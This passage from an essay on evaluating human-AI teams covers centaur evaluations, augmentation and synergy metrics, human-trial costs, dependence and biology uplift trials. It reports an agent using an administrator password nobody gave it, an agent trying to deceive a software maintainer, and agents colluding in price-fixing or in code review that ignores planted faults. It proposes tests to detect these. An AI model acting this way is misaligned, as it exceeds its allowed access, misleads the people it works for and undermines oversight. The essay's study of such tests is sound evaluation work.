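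An evaluator deciding on restrictions would need only one transcript to conclude that the agent can find and use a password nobody gave it. The developer's approval doesn't excuse the agent, because the evaluator has to expect careless approvals. The evaluator would then repeat the run with an explicit ban on using other accounts, and keep administrator passwords out of the agent's reach.

An evaluator looking for cooperation gaps would notice that the question was vague. "Existing access" could mean the developer's own account, and the developer didn't ask whether it did. The remedy might be for the agent to name the account it wants to use, for a screen to show the permissions involved, or for the developer to read requests before approving them.

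Both evaluators are right, and their conclusions affect each other's numbers. Suppose developers alone finish 70 of 100 such jobs, the agent alone finishes 60 and the pair finishes 80, so augmentation is 10 points. Suppose also that in six of those 80 jobs the agent used a password nobody had given it. The rate of unauthorised access is then 6% across the 100 jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%. But if those six jobs count as failures, the pair finished only 74 and augmentation falls to 4 points. An evaluator therefore needs to decide what the agent was allowed to do before measuring how well the pair worked.

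### The case for evaluating human–AI teams

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field puts too much effort into testing AI systems on their own. It assumes that benchmarks steer development because researchers work on whatever earns a better score. This is plausible, and the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench matter largely because developers compete on those tests.

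Their next premise is that most benchmarks compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone, which makes replacing the person the implicit goal. That describes many benchmarks well, but it fits AISI's ranges less well because AISI measures hacking ability to prepare for it.

They then argue from economics that technology that complements workers tends to raise productivity and can raise wages and employment, while technology that substitutes for workers can displace them and increase inequality. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) had similarly argued that businesses and governments have too much incentive to automate, and that workers lose bargaining power when machines replicate what they do. This is the weakest step in the argument from tests to outcomes, because helping workers doesn't guarantee their jobs. If AI makes each programmer 50% more productive and demand for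 software stays the same, a company needs a third fewer programmers.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that tests of AI alone neglect abilities that a partner needs, such as asking questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to the user and helping the user learn. The medical trial supports this, because the chatbots' exam scores didn't predict how well people did when using them. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) supports it too. It compared how well AI models did seven work tasks themselves with how well they advised a weaker model on the same tasks. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and on five tasks the best model at the work didn't give the best advice. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice at all. But a person may use advice differently from a weaker model, and AI judges scored the work.

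Kulveit and colleagues' last premise is that some benefits and dangers appear only when people and AI systems interact. They conclude that the central question should be how much better people can reach their goals with AI. The premises about neglected abilities and interaction support this conclusion even without the economic argument.

They propose three tiers of testing:

1. Standalone benchmarks screen for basic capability, quickly and cheaply.
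2. Simulated people stand in for users while developers try out different designs.
3. Real people take part before deployment, or when researchers need a baseline in a new field.

They also propose measuring more than the finished work. One group of measures covers the team's results, including quality, time, consistency and originality. Another covers the effects on the person, including satisfaction, mental effort, learning, sense of control and whether the person trusts the system when they should. The rest cover the interaction, such as how well the partners understand each other and recover from mistakes.

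They suggest first comparing how a developer alone, an AI system alone, a developer and AI working at the same time, and a developer and AI taking turns handle real software problems. Researchers would count the problems solved, measure how long they took to solve, and check whether developers accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. Developers would also work on separate problems without AI before and after the session.

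### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call a test of this kind a centaur evaluation. They argue that it would direct developers towards helping people and let researchers measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists what a designer has to specify: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. The designer can also choose to save the transcripts.

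The page summarises performance with a production function, which economists use to relate inputs to output:

Y = f(K, L)

Here K is the budget of tokens or computing power, L is the minutes of human time and Y is the team's score. If K is zero, Y is the score of the person working alone, and if L is zero, it is the score of the AI system working alone. The designer can also work out how much another minute of human time or another token adds to the score.

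The formula is useful because a single team score can hide who did the work. Suppose that a person scores 60 alone in 30 minutes and then works with one of two invented models:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 50 |
| Person with model | 82 | 78 |
| Augmentation (gain over the person alone) | 22 | 18 |
| Synergy (gain over the better of the two) | 2 | 18 |
| Gain from adding the person | 2 | 28 |

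Model X gives the best result, but the person contributes almost nothing. A leaderboard based on team scores would rank it first, which could still encourage automation. Ranking by synergy would put Model Y first, even though the user gets worse work. This is a problem for both proposals, because a team test rewards replacing the person whenever the best strategy is to accept whatever the model produces. Designers should publish all three scores and avoid ranking models by how much human help they need.

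Tests of cooperation also need tasks on which the person can contribute. A designer can let human-AI pairs attempt an existing benchmark or write new tasks for them. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses new coding tasks with vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. The pass rate was 0.67% for models alone, 18.89% for 45 experienced users alone, and 31.11% for the users with AI help. Augmentation (the gain over users alone) and synergy (the gain over the better of users alone and models alone) were both about 12 points.

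Models scored near zero by design. Luo and colleagues kept a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of the examples and several leading models each solved at most 10%. They also looked for tasks that were inefficient to do by hand. The results can therefore help researchers study how people guide an agent past its limits, but they don't show how often ordinary programming needs a person. As models improve, the designers will have to replace tasks that no longer need both a person and an agent.

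The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, so the best evidence on the idea comes from other researchers' trials.

### Cost, simulated people and the need for tests of AI alone

People are expensive to test and differ greatly. To detect a difference between 70% and 75% success with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,250 people per model, or 12,500 for ten models, if each person does one task. Giving each person several tasks reduces the number, but repeating the test for every new version of a model is still hard.

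Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms, recruit crowdworkers and reserve real people for the most important tests. This is a good answer for products used by millions, especially since the medical trial's participants cost so little, but it is less convincing for work that needs scarce experts. Another difficulty is that many developers in METR's second trial no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay.

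Simulated people are cheaper than real ones but may behave differently, as the simulated patients in the medical trial did. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulations probably underrepresent tiredness, emotions and biases, and want developers to use them only for early screening. Even then, a developer who tries hundreds of designs on a simulated user will tend to pick ones that exploit its quirks. Regular checks with real people would reveal this.

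Signals from usage logs have the same problem. A short conversation may mean that the user got a good answer or that they gave up. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that developers need to know what such a signal measures before training a model to improve it.

They want to keep tests of AI alone, and give self-driving cars as an example of a system that needs both kinds of test. Standalone tests also provide the baseline for measuring synergy, and some agents have no human partner. For example, adding a helpful user to AISI's July 2026 test could have hidden how the agents behaved unsupervised.

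### Agreeable systems and dependent users

A team test can also reward a system for pleasing its user. Suppose a user's first judgement is right in 70 of 100 decisions. An assistant that always agrees leaves the total at 70. Another assistant corrects 20 of the 30 mistakes but talks the user out of five correct judgements, which raises the total to 85. The user may still prefer the assistant that always agreed, and if the developer gave satisfaction enough weight, they would choose that assistant despite its lower total.

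The measures Kulveit and colleagues propose could detect this, because they include the quality of the work and whether users trust the system appropriately. But those measures must be able to outweigh user satisfaction. Evaluators could also plant mistakes in the user's starting information and count how often the user and the system together correct them.

Dependence is harder to detect in a short test. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial of AI feedback for students in which almost all the benefits disappeared after researchers withdrew the feedback. The students kept little of what the feedback had seemed to give them, though they had not necessarily lost any skill.

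A loss of skill can even make a system look more useful. Suppose people score 60 alone and 80 with AI, so augmentation is 20 points. After a year of use, they still score 80 with AI but only 50 alone. Augmentation has risen to 30 points only because people got worse at working alone. The before-and-after problems in the trial that Kulveit and colleagues propose would reveal the loss of skill if the trial lasted long enough. The trial would also need a comparison group without AI, because people's skills change for other reasons too.

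Dependence isn't always bad. Few people worry about needing a calculator for long division. Dependence matters more when a person has to catch the system's mistakes, because someone who can no longer do the work may not recognise a bad result.

### A biology trial of people working with AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe tests for dangerous abilities as "in essence, evaluations of a human-AI team". This is true of tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, since a person would have to do the laboratory work. They add that testing the AI system alone would greatly underestimate such risks, but a large trial from 2025 suggests that testing it alone can overestimate them.

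*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI companies' biological safety filters were off, as in testing to restrict a system. Those assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

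| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost every step, even when they didn't finish.

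In a trial of an educational tool, this result would be disappointing but useful. Participants with AI got workable instructions for growing cells, but the models often made mistakes in choosing DNA sequences and materials. Forty percent of these participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A designer could respond with better training and visual guidance.

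The low completion rates made the trial too weak to settle whether a model should be restricted, even though they seem reassuring. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A company that restricts models only after a statistically significant result would not act on this evidence, but one that restricts any model that might double a novice's chance of success at a typical task would have to, because the interval for that effect extends past two. With so much at stake, the stricter rule is better, provided that the restriction leaves legitimate researchers enough access.

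The researchers caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and later models may help more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could carry out the whole project.

The two aims can conflict here. Better visual guidance would help students learn ordinary laboratory skills, but it could also help someone with harmful plans. A finding that novices get little help from AI may therefore no longer hold once a company improves the interface, even if the model stays the same.

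### Deciding what counts as help

In these tests, researchers usually call augmentation "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that organisations use the word differently. RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from AI, while the UK institute used it for help with harmful tasks. The calculation is the same, but a positive result is bad news rather than good when the task is harmful.

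*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Amazon with criteria set in advance. People with limited scientific training wrote plans for simulated attacks. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which groups had used AI. The study confirmed a material improvement only in the plans for radiological attacks, and Amazon used the results in decisions about safeguards and deployment.

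The design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. However, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from having more time. Attributing all of it to the model would then make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake when testing whether to restrict a system. In a study of whether AI helps people improve their work, the same mistake would overstate the tool's benefit.

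*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) instead recommends that such studies describe how AI changes people's behaviour, rather than use a statistical test to settle whether uplift occurred. It argues that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them. Amazon's study shows that companies do make yes-or-no decisions, but a company can still use a description of which help made the difference to restrict specific functions instead of withholding the whole model.

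The main comparison in the centaur proposal can also serve as a warning about automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on AI research tasks. If AI systems working alone did best, that would indicate more potential to automate the research. A cooperation researcher might see the same result as a sign that the mixed teams need a better way of working together.

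### Cooperation that harms other people

The abilities that help agents work together can also help them cause harm together. Two agents that fix prices for competing sellers need to understand each other's aims, communicate, keep their promises and enforce the agreement, which are the four capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues associate with cooperation. The Hugging Face attack was also a joint effort. Agents that score higher on CooperBench would therefore be more useful to a software team, but they could probably also work together better on something harmful.

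Evaluators can test whether agents cooperate at the right times. For example, one agent could submit code with a planted fault for a second agent to review. In half the runs, the first agent would ask the reviewer to ignore the fault. If the reviewer approved 10% of the faulty changes without the request and 35% with it, the request would have raised the approval rate by 25 percentage points. A reviewer that ignored every message would show no such effect but would be useless in a team, so evaluators should also measure how well reviewers respond to legitimate requests.

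As with the clumsy agents in the fraud tests, a low rate of collusion is weak reassurance if the agents can't coordinate on anything. Later agents may cooperate better and be no less willing to collude.

Understanding people carries a similar danger, because an assistant that recognises what its user has misunderstood can either correct the mistake or take advantage of it. If the Mythos 5 agent had succeeded in deceiving the software maintainer in July, a test that measured only whether the maintainer agreed would have counted the deception as good teamwork. Evaluators can avoid this by checking whether the person would still agree after learning all the relevant facts, and whether the agreement harms anyone else.

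### Restrictions that help people and agents work together

Restrictions can also make cooperation possible. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 per task but has a one-in-1,000 chance on each task of doing $100,000 of damage to a database. The expected damage is $100 per task, so the company shouldn't use the agent. If limited access and backups reduce the possible damage to $10,000 and the saving to $45, the expected damage is $10 per task and the agent is worth using.

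The Relic results suggest that limits also help partners rely on each other's promises. A person who knows that an agent can't change the live database doesn't have to check every command for that danger, and can pay more attention to whether the work is right.

A restriction can also interfere with legitimate work, for example when a monitor keeps interrupting it or the agent has to ask permission for every small step. People who receive too many requests may approve them without reading, like the developer in the export example. The company therefore has to test the pair again after it restricts the agent.

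In that example, the company could remove the administrator's password and repeat the 100 jobs. If the agent now asked for a new password and the pair finished 77 jobs, all with proper access, that would be three more than the 74 they had finished properly before. If the new limits also blocked files that the agent needed and the pair finished only 65, the developers would do better on their own and would have a reason to get around the limits.
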